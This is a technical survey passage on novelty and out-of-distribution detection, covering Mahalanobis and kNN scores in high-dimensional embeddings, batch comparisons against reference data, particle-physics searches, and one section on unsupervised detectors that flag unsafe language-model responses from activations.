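A useful feature that a network has learned can be obscured by its many other features. Suppose dogs differ from trucks by five standard deviations in one direction and vary like trucks in every other direction. The Mahalanobis distance detects the dogs with an AUROC above 0.99 in two dimensions, about 0.96 in 32 dimensions, and 0.67 in the 768 dimensions of a typical ViT embedding. The difference between dogs and trucks adds 25 to the average squared distance in every case, but the random variation from the other directions grows with the number of dimensions.

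Li and colleagues measured this effect by giving the detector another unfair advantage. They ran principal component analysis on normal and novel embeddings together, kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, and used whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear oracle, so the networks had learned useful features that the ordinary distance did not make good use of.

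Choosing those components requires examples of the novelties. In one ViT, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that data set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. A likely reason is that mixing a group of novelties into the data adds variance along the direction that separates the group from the rest, so the analysis keeps that direction and drops others that would separate a different group.

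Two established variants try to solve the problem using only normal data. The relative Mahalanobis distance takes the ordinary distance and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the normal data, which cancels variation that the classes share. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the logits with the size of the part of the embedding outside the main components. Li and colleagues found that, on the ViTs, both variants gave negligible gains on ImageNet-OOD or did worse than the ordinary distance.

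### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs, doubt on familiar ones

Li and colleagues found that the logits of ImageNet classifiers can mislead in both of the ways shown by the car and truck example. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. The networks' predictions were much less confident for these photographs than for other normal ones. With the multi-label images as the normal data, the logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

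The networks were also confident about many images of unknown kinds. On the "striped" class of Textures, logit-based scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of the novel ones. Energy and two similar scores accepted over 60%.

A language model gave similar results. BART, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on test data like its training data. At thresholds that accepted 95% of normal pairs, its logit-based scores also accepted about 95% of sentence pairs built from image captions, roughly what random scores would accept, and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering data set. But the caption pairs pose the same task in a different style, and the model may well answer many of them correctly, so failing to detect them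 as novel may not be a failure of the system as a whole.

### Changing the classifier

Outlier exposure is one of several remedies that alter the network's training. It adds a collection of unrelated images and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved the detection of most new classes but did not help with handwritten digits, which look little like the added images. It also made the network less confident on familiar classes photographed or processed differently, and cut its accuracy on them by over 10%.

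Another remedy is to add a class for everything unknown. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. At test time it classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class covers novelties that someone roughly anticipated.

Some researchers train several networks, or estimate a distribution over one network's weights, and measure how much the predictions for an input disagree. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks with more training data. When Li and colleagues gave such a classifier more images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, it got worse at detecting other classes, and its performance approached that of a single network.

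Larger networks trained on more varied data detect novelties better. Among 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately were generally better at novelty detection. On ImageNet-OOD, however, the improvement was slow, and the linear oracle still had an error of over 5% with the largest network tested. Some networks did much better than their accuracy suggested because their earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Because they had already been trained on similar images, their results are weak evidence of how well they would detect inputs that no one anticipated.

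A more targeted approach restores the features that classification discards. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) study networks trained on one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs, in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. All the classes share the same general appearance, so the network can meet its training objective without representing it. On six of their eight data sets, the embeddings of normal images had an effective number of dimensions close to the number of classes, although the embedding space had 2,048 dimensions.

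Suppose such a collapse shrinks z₂ by a factor of 100 for every input to the car and truck classifier, so that the dog moves from 1 to 0.01 in that direction. The difference in z₂ then barely affects the kNN score. An exact Mahalanobis distance would be unaffected, because the normal spread has shrunk equally. But programmers often add a small constant to the covariance to keep the calculation stable, and a constant of 0.01 would cut the contribution of z₂ from 25 to 0.01.

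Yang, Kar and colleagues counter the collapse with a second network, DINOv2, which learned general visual features from a large image collection without labels. For each training image they take the DINOv2 embedding, remove the directions that separate the class averages, and call the remainder u. While the new classifier learns its classes, an extra layer h must also predict u from the classifier's embedding z:

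$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,E\left[1-\cos\big(h(z),\,u\big)\right].$$

They discard the extra layer and DINOv2 after training, so the finished classifier runs at its original speed. With a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, the average AUROCs over the eight data sets changed as follows:

| Score | Far novelties, ordinary training | Far, with teacher | Near novelties, ordinary training | Near, with teacher |
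|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.730 | 0.766 |
| Energy | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.729 | 0.770 |
| kNN | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.912 | 0.956 | 0.724 | 0.776 |

Here "near" novelties are held-out classes of the same kind of image, and "far" novelties are a different kind of image, such as street scenes shown to a tissue classifier. The teacher improved every score on average, but not on every data set, and classification accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 points. The gains were smaller when the student was also a DINOv2 network, presumably because the teacher had less to add.

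The method answers part of the criticism by Li and colleagues, because suitable training can preserve features that ordinary classification loses, even without examples of the novelties. It improves detection of near novelties, but performance remains poor, and Yang, Kar and colleagues describe the problem of detecting them as "largely unsolved".

### Changing the distance

Someone who cannot retrain the network can still choose a better distance. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) looked for properties of normal embeddings that predict when the Mahalanobis distance works. The best predictor they found across many pretrained networks was the local intrinsic dimension, estimated from the 50 nearest neighbours, multiplied by how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Novelty detection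 was better in networks where this product was lower. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of detection, even among networks whose accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

They also used the product to adjust the embeddings before fitting the Gaussians. The adjustment keeps each vector's direction and changes its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}}.$$

At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = 1 every vector has length 1. At β = 0.5 a vector of length 16 shrinks to length 4. The user tries several values, recomputes the product from normal data each time, and keeps the β that minimises it. On one network of the BEiT v2 family, the adjusted Mahalanobis distance had an error rate of 37.2%, compared with 42.6% for kNN and 52.2% for softmax. (The measure is FPR@95, the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the positive class, whichever class a paper counts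 as positive.)

This partly answers the objection that nobody can tune a distance without novelties, since β depends only on normal data. But β is still a single adjustment for all novelties, and the product correlates with detection only across networks. That correlation can help in choosing a network, but not in predicting which group of inputs the detector will miss.

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the Mahalanobis calculation using only the directions in which the features vary most, or only those in which they vary least. Some networks needed just a few of the high-variance directions. In a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, the best detection came mainly from the low-variance directions, which principal component analysis would drop first.

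Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from diversity instead of distance. They scale every embedding h to length 1 and measure how diverse each class is, then how much the diversity would rise if the new input joined it. For class c with N training embeddings, the matrix ρ and the diversity V are

$$\rho_c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h_ih_i^\top,\qquad V(\rho_c)=\frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}(\rho_c^2)},\qquad \Delta_c(x)=\log V(\rho_c')-\log V(\rho_c),$$

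where ρ′ includes the new input. If all members of a class are identical, V is 1. If they are spread equally over ten perpendicular directions, it is 10.

They present the score as a new approach that needs no density model. For a large class, though, the formula simplifies to

$$N\,\Delta_c(x)\approx 2\left[1-\frac{\text{average of }(h\cdot h_i)^2\text{ over the class}}{\text{average of }(h_i\cdot h_j)^2\text{ within the class}}\right].$$

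The numerator averages the new input's similarity to every training point, as a kernel density estimate does, so the score is closer to the older methods than its derivation suggests. In practice, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only each class's main direction, weight the classes by the network's predicted probabilities, and may subtract a similar score for the whole data set. The resulting score uses both the embedding and the logits.

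The method took 0.78 milliseconds to score an image on a ResNet-50, including the time to run the network, compared with 64.66 milliseconds for a recent relative Mahalanobis method. It worked as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it.

### Near and far novelties on the same networks

Pasarkar and Dieng compared 12 detectors on identical networks, which separates the effect of the score from that of the embedding. Averaging their AUROCs over near and far data sets gives:

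| Normal data | Novelties | Softmax | kNN | Relative Mahalanobis | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.827 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.754 | 0.670 | 0.793 | 0.807 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.918 | 0.937 |

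The density-type scores beat softmax on far novelties for all three kinds of normal data. On near novelties, they kept their lead with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, but the lead nearly disappeared with CIFAR-100 and shrank or reversed with ImageNet. With ImageNet, kNN was the best of all 12 detectors on Textures (AUROC 0.937) but did much worse than softmax on new classes of ordinary objects. Images of surfaces without objects lie far from everything in the training set, while an unfamiliar breed of dog may lie closer to some training image than many normal images do.

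The results for the single-domain networks of Yang, Kar and colleagues resemble those for CIFAR-100. With ordinary training, the four scores were nearly equal on near novelties, at 0.72 to 0.73. On far novelties, the Mahalanobis distance scored about ten points higher than softmax.

The Vendi score's lead over relative Mahalanobis comes partly from its use of the logits. When Pasarkar and Dieng weighted the Mahalanobis distances by the same class probabilities, the Vendi score's lead on ImageNet narrowed to 0.893 against 0.881 with a ResNet-50, and the weighted Mahalanobis score was higher with a ViT, at 0.884 against 0.875. Both scores have settings that the user must choose, and the researchers chose them using images of pure noise as substitutes for novel inputs.

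Detectors can also use embeddings from a network that was never trained on the task. By 2021, researchers had combined self-supervised features with Mahalanobis distances in a method called SSD. More recently, a Mahalanobis detector on embeddings from the frozen DINOv2 network reached an average AUROC of 0.996 on the far novelties of Yang, Kar and colleagues, better than any of the trained classifiers. On the near novelties it reached only 0.623, and all but one of the combinations of trained classifier and score did better. General features easily distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene, but they don't necessarily separate two types of tissue, which a specialised classifier had to learn to do.

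A one-class method on classifier embeddings had equally uneven results. Kernel principal component analysis fits a curved surface to normal embeddings, ignoring their class labels, and scores a new embedding by its distance from that surface. In Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, it was among the best methods on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 0.923. On ImageNet its average was 0.690, and on one set of near novelties its AUROC was 0.444, worse than guessing. The surface fitted to ImageNet's thousand classes may also cover much of the space between them.

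The ranking changes again when the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2026), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier judged detectors by how many wrong answers remain among the inputs they accept, as the threshold varies. For errors on familiar images, softmax and related scores did best on both convolutional networks and ViTs. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the classes did best on convolutional networks, while kernel principal component analysis and a gradient-based score stayed competitive on ViTs.

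This makes sense, because a softmax score measures doubt about the label, and doubtful labels are often wrong. It also helps reconcile two earlier medical studies that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe. A comparison of 24 detectors on medical images found that embedding-based methods usually beat probability-based ones at detecting novelties. Another study measured confident mistakes in four biomedical tasks, and none of the more advanced methods it tested consistently beat softmax.

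"Near" and "far" are also rough labels. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier assigned them by measuring distances in the embeddings of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. House numbers were at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from Tiny ImageNet, and the reverse was true of photographs of places. A detector's scores on "far" novelties may therefore not be comparable between papers.

### Unsafe responses from language models

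Language models offer a direct test of one-class detectors, because developers have many examples of safe behaviour but cannot list every unsafe one. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models. They tested the detectors on requests for harmful content, toxic language, and adversarial attacks designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The detectors use the model's activations (its internal values) from one layer at the end of its own response. They therefore score an exchange after the model has answered, and would have to run earlier to screen prompts.

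The method tries to avoid high dimension by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a longer vector in which most entries are zero. For some of the models, it turned 4,096 values into 16,384 features, of which about 100 were active at once. The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, works in four steps:

1. Divide the safe feature vectors into clusters and record each cluster's average, μ.
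2. Make a mask m that keeps only the features most often active across all the safe data.
3. Assign a new feature vector z to the cluster with the nearest average.
4. Sum the absolute differences between z and μ over the features in the mask.

The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask and a small adjustment to the autoencoder for each cluster, and scores how badly the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs the activation. Averaged over the five models with at least eight billion parameters, the results were:

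| Detector | Uses unsafe examples | AUROC | Unsafe caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnedMask-LoRA | No | 0.909 | 62% |
| FreqMask-KM | No | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture on activations | No | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis on activations | No | 0.893 | 48% |
| One-class support vector machine | No | 0.858 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD | No | 0.491 | 6% |
| Linear classifier | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |

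One-class detection is feasible on these activations despite their thousands of dimensions, but classical density methods applied directly to them did about as well as the new methods. Deep SVDD, which learns its own representation from safe data, did no better than chance. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, no method trained without unsafe examples reached an AUROC of 0.80.

The experiments support the claim that the features are sparse better than the claim that they are local. Chen and colleagues argue that each neighbourhood of safe inputs uses its own small set of features. But FreqMask-KM applies one mask everywhere, and a version with a separate mask for each cluster had an average AUROC of only 0.790. Removing the mask lowered AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090 on the two largest models, but made almost no difference on two others and little on a third.

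A supervised classifier did much better on these tests because it was trained on unsafe examples of the kinds it had to detect. The one-class detectors don't need those examples, which is their main advantage when new attacks keep appearing, but they raise many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, LearnedMask-LoRA at these settings would flag about 62 of them along with 495 safe ones.

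New but harmless text causes a worse problem. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of safe text absent from the training data, the AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. On three of the six models, the detector ranked unsafe responses below safe ones, both normal and newly added, more often than above them. This happened because the detector had learned to recognize familiar text, and new harmless text can be less familiar than harmful text.

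Chen and colleagues largely corrected this by using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new safe ones to shift and rescale the scores within each cluster. The AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on every model. However, the corrected detector is no longer unsupervised, and an ordinary classifier with labels reached 0.953 to 0.981 on the same test. The correction works because the new inputs are unevenly spread across the clusters. In Llama 3 8B, unsafe responses gathered in a few clusters and unfamiliar safe text in a few others, while held-out normal text filled the clusters in much the same proportions as the training data. This pattern is obvious from the number of inputs in each cluster but can't be seen in a single input's score.

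## Comparing a batch with reference data to find new groups

In the safety tests by Chen and colleagues, the number of inputs in each cluster showed a pattern that no single input's score could. Batch comparisons are designed to find such patterns.

### Why a group can stand out when its members do not

Suppose a fault on the panel of 1,000 sensors moves the average input by a distance s from the centre. This adds s² to the expected squared length of a single input. Among normal inputs, the squared length has a standard deviation of 44.7, so a change of two standard deviations requires s² = 89.4, or s near 9.5.

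Averaging 50 inputs from the same fault leaves the shift alone but divides the variance of every coordinate by 50. The squared length of the average, multiplied by 50, varies just as a single input's does, but the fault now adds 50s² to it. A shift near 1.3 is enough for the same change. For n inputs in d dimensions, the required shift is

$$s_n=\frac{(8d)^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

If all the sensors share a shift of 1.3 equally, each reading moves by only about 0.04. This is the author's calculation for ideal Gaussian data, not a published result.

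However, the calculation assumes we know which 50 inputs belong together. If they arrive among 950 normal inputs, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 from the 1,000. Averaging the whole batch avoids this choice, but the normal inputs dilute the fault, so the required shift rises to about 6.0.

A search that chooses groups by looking at the data will find convincing shifts even in entirely normal data, unless it allows for that selection. For example, if we pick any direction and select the 50 of 1,000 normal inputs that lie farthest along it, the selection moves their average by about 2.1 in that direction. The squared length of the average is then 4.7 standard deviations above the value expected for 50 normal inputs chosen at random. The simple calculation still applies when something other than the readings defines the group, such as a shared camera, customer or software version.

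### Classifying the batch against the reference data

In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) train an ordinary classifier to tell the reference data from a new, unlabeled batch, most of which may be normal. The method works because only novelties make the two samples differ.

Let h₀ be the density of normal data and h₁ the density of novelties, which make up a share π of the batch. The batch then has density h_X = (1 − π)h₀ + πh₁, and dividing by h₀ gives

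$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}.$$

The ratio on the right, h₁/h₀, is the optimal score according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but estimating it directly requires examples of novelties. The ratio on the left can be estimated from the two samples alone, and it ranks inputs in the same order because it increases with h₁/h₀. This holds for every novelty distribution, so the method doesn't need to assume that novelties are spread uniformly.

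No detector that relied on the sensor's normal density alone could detect the worn part that always returns a value between 0.95 and 1.05. In a batch where this part produces 6% of the readings, the ratio h_X/h₀ is about 3.4 inside that interval and 0.94 everywhere else, so any threshold between those values flags exactly that interval. Nobody could have written this rule from the reference data alone. Once the classifier has learned it, it can also score later readings one at a time.

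The result holds only if the share π is above zero and the family of classifiers includes one that attains the best detection rate at exactly the chosen false positive rate. The reference data and the normal part of the batch must also come from the same distribution, which is much harder to ensure in a deployed system.

Even when all these conditions hold, novelties are harder to detect if they make up only a small share π of the batch. Blanchard and colleagues prove that errors in separating the two samples can grow by a factor of 1/π when they carry over to novelty detection. If 1% of the batch is novel, that factor is 100.

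They tested the method on 18 standard data sets, with one class as normal and another as novel. Both the batch method and the ordinary detector used kernel density estimates, so the difference between them comes from the batch. These are some of the AUROCs on held-out data:

| Data set | Coordinates | Reference density alone | Batch 50% novel | Batch 20% novel | Batch 10% novel | No novelties in batch |
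|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| Heart | 13 | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Sonar | 60 | 0.688 | 0.752 | 0.595 | 0.556 | 0.510 |
| Splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
| Mushrooms | 112 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.566 |

On the splice dataset, the novelties lay where normal data were dense, so the reference density alone did worse than guessing. In the last column, the classifier has to separate two samples of normal data. It learns nothing, so its AUROC stays close to 0.5.

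Blanchard and colleagues conclude that using the batch helps more as dimension grows, because novelties in many dimensions are less likely to be uniform where they overlap normal data. The Sonar data set does not fit this pattern, possibly because its batches were so small that they held fewer than ten novelties when 10% of the batch was novel. Across all 18 data sets, the batch method ranked clearly ahead of the ordinary detector when 50% of the batch was novel, but behind it at 10%.

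They suggest adding artificial, uniformly distributed inputs to the batch when novelties make up a small share of it. These inputs push the classifier towards the ordinary density rule when real novelties are scarce, but real novelties outweigh them when common. A version that added half as many artificial inputs as real ones had the best average rank when novelties made up 10% of the batch, though its lead over the ordinary detector was too small to be statistically clear.

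The comparison also gives a lower bound on the share of novelties. Any rule that flags inputs satisfies

$$\pi\ \ge\ \frac{P_X(\text{flag})-P_0(\text{flag})}{1-P_0(\text{flag})},$$

because the normal inputs in the batch can account for no more than their usual rate of flags. For the worn part, the rule flags 8.3% of the batch and 2.4% of normal readings, which gives back the true share of 6%. (With real samples, the calculation needs an allowance for chance.) Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound exists without further assumptions, since novelties can be arbitrarily similar to normal data. A batch comparison can therefore establish that novelties are present, but never that they are absent.

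Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024), in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, study how small a share of novelties in a batch can be detected, motivated by the search for rare cells in blood samples. They start with the best case, where the densities of both the normal data and the novelties are known. For a batch of n points, the smallest detectable share falls as 1/√n if the novelties overlap the normal data, and as 1/n if they lie in a region with almost no normal data. At the 1/n rate, a few novelties are enough however large the batch is.

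For the worn part, whose readings overlap the normal ones, this means that about 8 faulty readings in a batch of 1,000 give an even chance of detection at a 5% false alarm rate. In a batch of 100,000, about 81 are needed. Larger batches reveal rarer faults, but only if the fault produces more readings in total. Gaucher and colleagues note that without examples of the novelties, one can only test whether the two samples differ, and the requirements are higher.

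### Isolation and clustering

*Novelty Detection Meets Collider Physics*, by Hajer, Li and colleagues (2018), compares the samples through distances to neighbours. For each input in the batch, let d_ref be its mean distance to its k nearest reference points, and d_batch the mean distance to its nearest neighbours in the batch. The two scores start from

$$\Delta_{\text{iso}}=\frac{d_{\text{ref}}-\langle d'_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\langle d'^{\,2}_{\text{ref}}\rangle^{1/2}},\qquad
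\Delta_{\text{clu}}=\frac{d_{\text{batch}}^{-m}-d_{\text{ref}}^{-m}}{d_{\text{ref}}^{-m/2}}.$$

The isolation score Δ_iso is related to the local outlier factor. It compares the input's distance with d′_ref, the same distance measured from each of the input's reference neighbours, and does not use the rest of the batch.

In the clustering score Δ_clu, as in the kNN score, a neighbour distance d in m dimensions implies a density proportional to d^(−m). The numerator is therefore the batch's local surplus over the reference prediction, and the denominator is roughly the chance variation in the predicted count. If the samples differ in size, k has to change in proportion. The Gaussian cumulative distribution then converts both scores to values between 0 and 1, O_iso and O_clu.

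Hajer and colleagues illustrate the difference with points on a plane. Their 10,000 reference points follow a standard Gaussian centred on the origin. The batch contains another 10,000 such points and 10,000 novelties from a narrower Gaussian centred on (0.5, 0.5), with a variance of 0.1 in each direction. The isolation score cannot detect the novelties because they lie well inside the normal data, but the clustering score can because the batch is about 14 times as dense as the reference data at the centre of the group. This is an easy case, since half the batch is novel.

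In the harder example, the group is centred on (1.5, 1.5), and there is one novelty for every 20 normal points. Many normal points also get high clustering scores, because the batch happens to be slightly dense around them. These chance surpluses shrink as 1/√k. The local density typically varies by about 10% with k = 100 and by about 41% with k = 6.

The false surpluses mostly occur near the middle of the normal data, where isolation scores are low. Hajer and colleagues therefore combine the two scores as

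$$O_{\text{comb}}=\sqrt{O_{\text{iso}}\,O_{\text{clu}}},$$

which improved sensitivity in this example by about 50% over either score alone. The combination has a cost, because it also lowers the scores of real groups in dense regions.

### Tests on simulated particle collisions

Much of the work on batch comparisons comes from particle physics, where the problem closely resembles the search for unforeseen failures. A collision that produces an unknown particle can look exactly like an ordinary one, so physicists look for a surplus of similar collisions instead of a single odd one. They don't know where the surplus will be or how wide it will be, and it may be a tiny share of the data. They can simulate both kinds of collision, so they can check what a method found. The analogy applies to detecting a new group but not to determining whether a model fails on it.

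Jiang, Juste and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting New Physics as Novelty*, tested nine combinations of position and width for the group of novelties. Each batch contained 100,000 normal points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and 1,000 novelties from a second Gaussian. The second Gaussian was centred 0, 1 or 2 units from the origin and had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6. The reference sample had 400,000 points.

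Isolation scores did worst when the group was at the centre, where novelties are less isolated than most normal points. They improved as the group moved outwards, and the group's width had much less effect. Clustering scores had AUROCs close to 1 for the narrowest groups at all three positions, but got worse as the groups widened.

Width matters so much because a narrow group raises the local density more than a wide one. A group of width 0.1 at the centre doubles the local density, but a group of width 0.6 placed one unit out raises the density at its own centre by only 4.6%. The method's estimate of the batch density, based on 1,000 neighbours, varies by about 3% by chance. This wide group at an intermediate distance was the hardest of the nine cases because neither score detected it well.

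To combine the scores, Jiang and colleagues exploit the fact that novelties from one place get similar isolation scores, even if those scores are low. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Compress the data to a few dimensions if necessary, and compute both scores.
2. Divide the isolation scores into ten bins and compare the number of batch inputs in each with the number that the reference data predict.
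3. Shift or reverse the order of the bins so that the bin with the most significant surplus gets the highest score.
4. Combine the reordered isolation score with the clustering score, and select the batch inputs above a threshold.
5. Train small neural networks to separate the selected inputs from the reference data, and use their average output as the final score.

The final score matched or beat the other batch scores in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions were the two wider groups at the centre, where the reordered isolation score was close to optimal. A supervised classifier, trained on labelled examples of the novelties, did much better only in the hardest case.

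A separate example used 10,000 normal points and 500 novelties, five times the share in the nine cases. Results are given in σ, the number of standard deviations by which a count exceeds what normal data alone predict. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery. The combined method reached about 24σ, the supervised classifier about 24.5σ, and the simpler combination by Hajer and colleagues about 17σ. Each figure is the maximum over many thresholds, so an analyst without labels would have to correct for choosing among thresholds. The result shows that a batch can largely replace labelled novelties when the group is compact, the space has two dimensions, and the reference data are accurate.

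Jiang and colleagues also simulated collisions that produce two photons, and compressed eight measurements of each collision to two. The novelties were either Higgs bosons, which form a narrow group within the ordinary data, or hypothetical supersymmetric particles, which scatter over its edge. The clustering score was better at detecting the Higgs bosons, the isolation score was better at detecting the supersymmetric particles, and the combined method detected both.

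However, the Higgs events formed a group only in a suitable space. An ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, spread them widely. They formed a group only after the researchers changed the training to preserve the photons' combined mass, which physicists already knew was informative. People who build general image or text embeddings seldom have similar knowledge of which features the examples of an unforeseen failure will share.

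### Distances raised to a high power

The clustering score raises distances to the power m, so it magnifies errors in them. If some disturbance changes a distance by 5%, the implied density changes by a factor of

$$1.05^{8}\approx1.5\quad\text{at }m=8,\qquad 1.05^{512}\approx7\times10^{10}\quad\text{at }m=512.$$

Hajer and colleagues compressed their data to eight dimensions, while many embeddings have 512 or more. A slightly noisier camera could increase all the distances in a batch by 5% without producing any new kind of image.

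If m is the intrinsic dimension of the data, random variation alone does not cause errors of this size, because neighbour distances vary less as the dimension grows. Using the number of coordinates instead can ruin the score. Suppose the data have 512 coordinates but vary in only eight directions, and k is 100. Chance then changes neighbour distances by about 1.25%, which is harmless at m = 8 but changes the estimated density by a factor of about 580 at m = 512.

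Counting both samples in the same ball avoids the power. If a ball holds 100 of 10,000 reference inputs and 25 of 1,000 new ones, the density ratio is 2.5% divided by 1%, or 2.5. The ball's volume cancels, so the calculation doesn't involve m.

Counting doesn't remove the deeper problem that neighbours in many dimensions may not belong to the same group. On the sensor panel, two inputs from a fault that shifts the average by 1.3 lie about 44.7 apart. An input from the fault and a normal input lie only 0.02 farther apart, while individual distances vary by about 1. The 50 inputs together contain enough evidence to reveal the fault, as the pooling calculation shows, but a nearest-neighbour comparison can't combine it. If the fault also reduces the spread in every coordinate by 10%, however, two faulty inputs lie about 40 apart, and faulty inputs tend to be each other's nearest neighbours.

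De Simone and Jacques (2018), in *Guiding New Physics Searches with Unsupervised Learning*, use nearest neighbours to estimate the density ratio at each point and combine the estimates into one measure of how much the two samples differ. As the samples grow, this measure converges to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. They list easy handling of high-dimensional data as an advantage, which is fair for the computation, but the convergence theorem does not give the number of inputs needed for a 512-dimensional embedding.

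Another common test pools the two samples and counts how often a point's nearest neighbours come from its own sample. New inputs that form a group will be each other's neighbours unusually often. The 2025 paper *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* points out that a very large reference sample weakens this test. Most matches are then between two reference points and carry no information about the batch. With 100,000 reference inputs and 1,000 new ones, about 99% of the points contributing to the count are reference points. Counting matches only around the new inputs avoids this problem.

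### Surpluses found by searching

A surplus is much less convincing if an analyst found it by searching many regions than if the region was chosen beforehand. Suppose we expect 24 normal inputs in a region. Chance produces 39 or more about 0.3% of the time, so an analyst who checks 1,000 such regions should expect about three of them to reach that count even if there are no novelties. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect.

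Searching more regions raises the chance of a false alarm, but a stricter threshold can compensate. If only one region is searched, a count of 33 is enough to flag it with a 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the count required in a region rises to 46 when searching 1,000 regions and 55 when searching a million. Because the threshold rises slowly, a large group can still be detected in a very wide search, but a group that adds only ten inputs to a region would usually be missed.

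The number of regions a method has searched can be hard to count. *Optimal Calibration for Multiple Testing against Local Inhomogeneity in Higher Dimension*, a 2009 paper on local comparisons of two samples, uses a ball around every point for every possible number of neighbours. With 10,000 points, that makes about 100 million overlapping balls. For each ball, it averages the sample labels of the points inside, using weights that depend on distance from the centre, and standardises the result so that balls of different sizes are comparable. To estimate how large the highest result gets by chance, one can shuffle the labels "reference" and "new" many times and repeat the whole search each time.

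A simpler remedy is to search for regions in half the batch and count inputs in the other half. Das, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection*, note that an independent test set removes the look-elsewhere effect even with a very large number of features. If the analyst uses half of the 1,000 sensor readings to find the worn part's interval, the other half should contain about 41 readings in that interval, against a predicted 12. That is still very strong evidence, although splitting the batch can hide smaller groups. If the analyst tests several regions found in the search, the counts in the second half still need a correction for the number of regions.

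A small group is much easier to confirm from the inputs with the highest scores than from an average over all inputs, such as a classifier's overall accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy above 50% on samples of equal size means that the samples differ, but even a perfect rule for the worn part would reach only 52.9%, because most of the batch is normal. With 500 held-out readings from each sample, that is 1.9 standard deviations above chance, while the count in the interval is about eight standard deviations above its prediction.

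### Drift that looks like a new group

Batch comparisons detect any local difference between the samples, whether or not it comes from a new process. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance over time*, a 2020 paper, illustrates a local density test with two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one wider than the other. The test marks several separate regions where the wider distribution has significantly higher density. Someone who saw only those regions might mistake them for new groups, although the whole distribution has spread out.

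Larger batches make this worse. If all of a sensor's readings drift upwards by 0.1, the interval between 0.95 and 1.05 receives about 10% more readings than before. In a batch of 1,000, the surplus is two or three readings, too few to notice. In a batch of a million, it is about 2,400 readings, or more than 15 standard deviations. A statistically significant surplus is evidence that the samples differ, but not that the extra readings form a distinct group.

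A change in the mix of familiar inputs has the same effect. If a camera system receives twice as many night photographs in winter, there will be a large, real surplus in the night region. Those photographs are not novelties, but the surplus may still be worth examining, especially if the model does worse at night.

Errors in the reference sample can also be mistaken for a new group. In a real search, Jiang and colleagues would have to simulate their reference data, and they acknowledge that errors in the simulation would introduce bias. They suggest predicting the ordinary data from neighbouring regions instead, which may reduce the error to below 10%. Even an error of several per cent would hide the 4.6% surplus in their hardest case.

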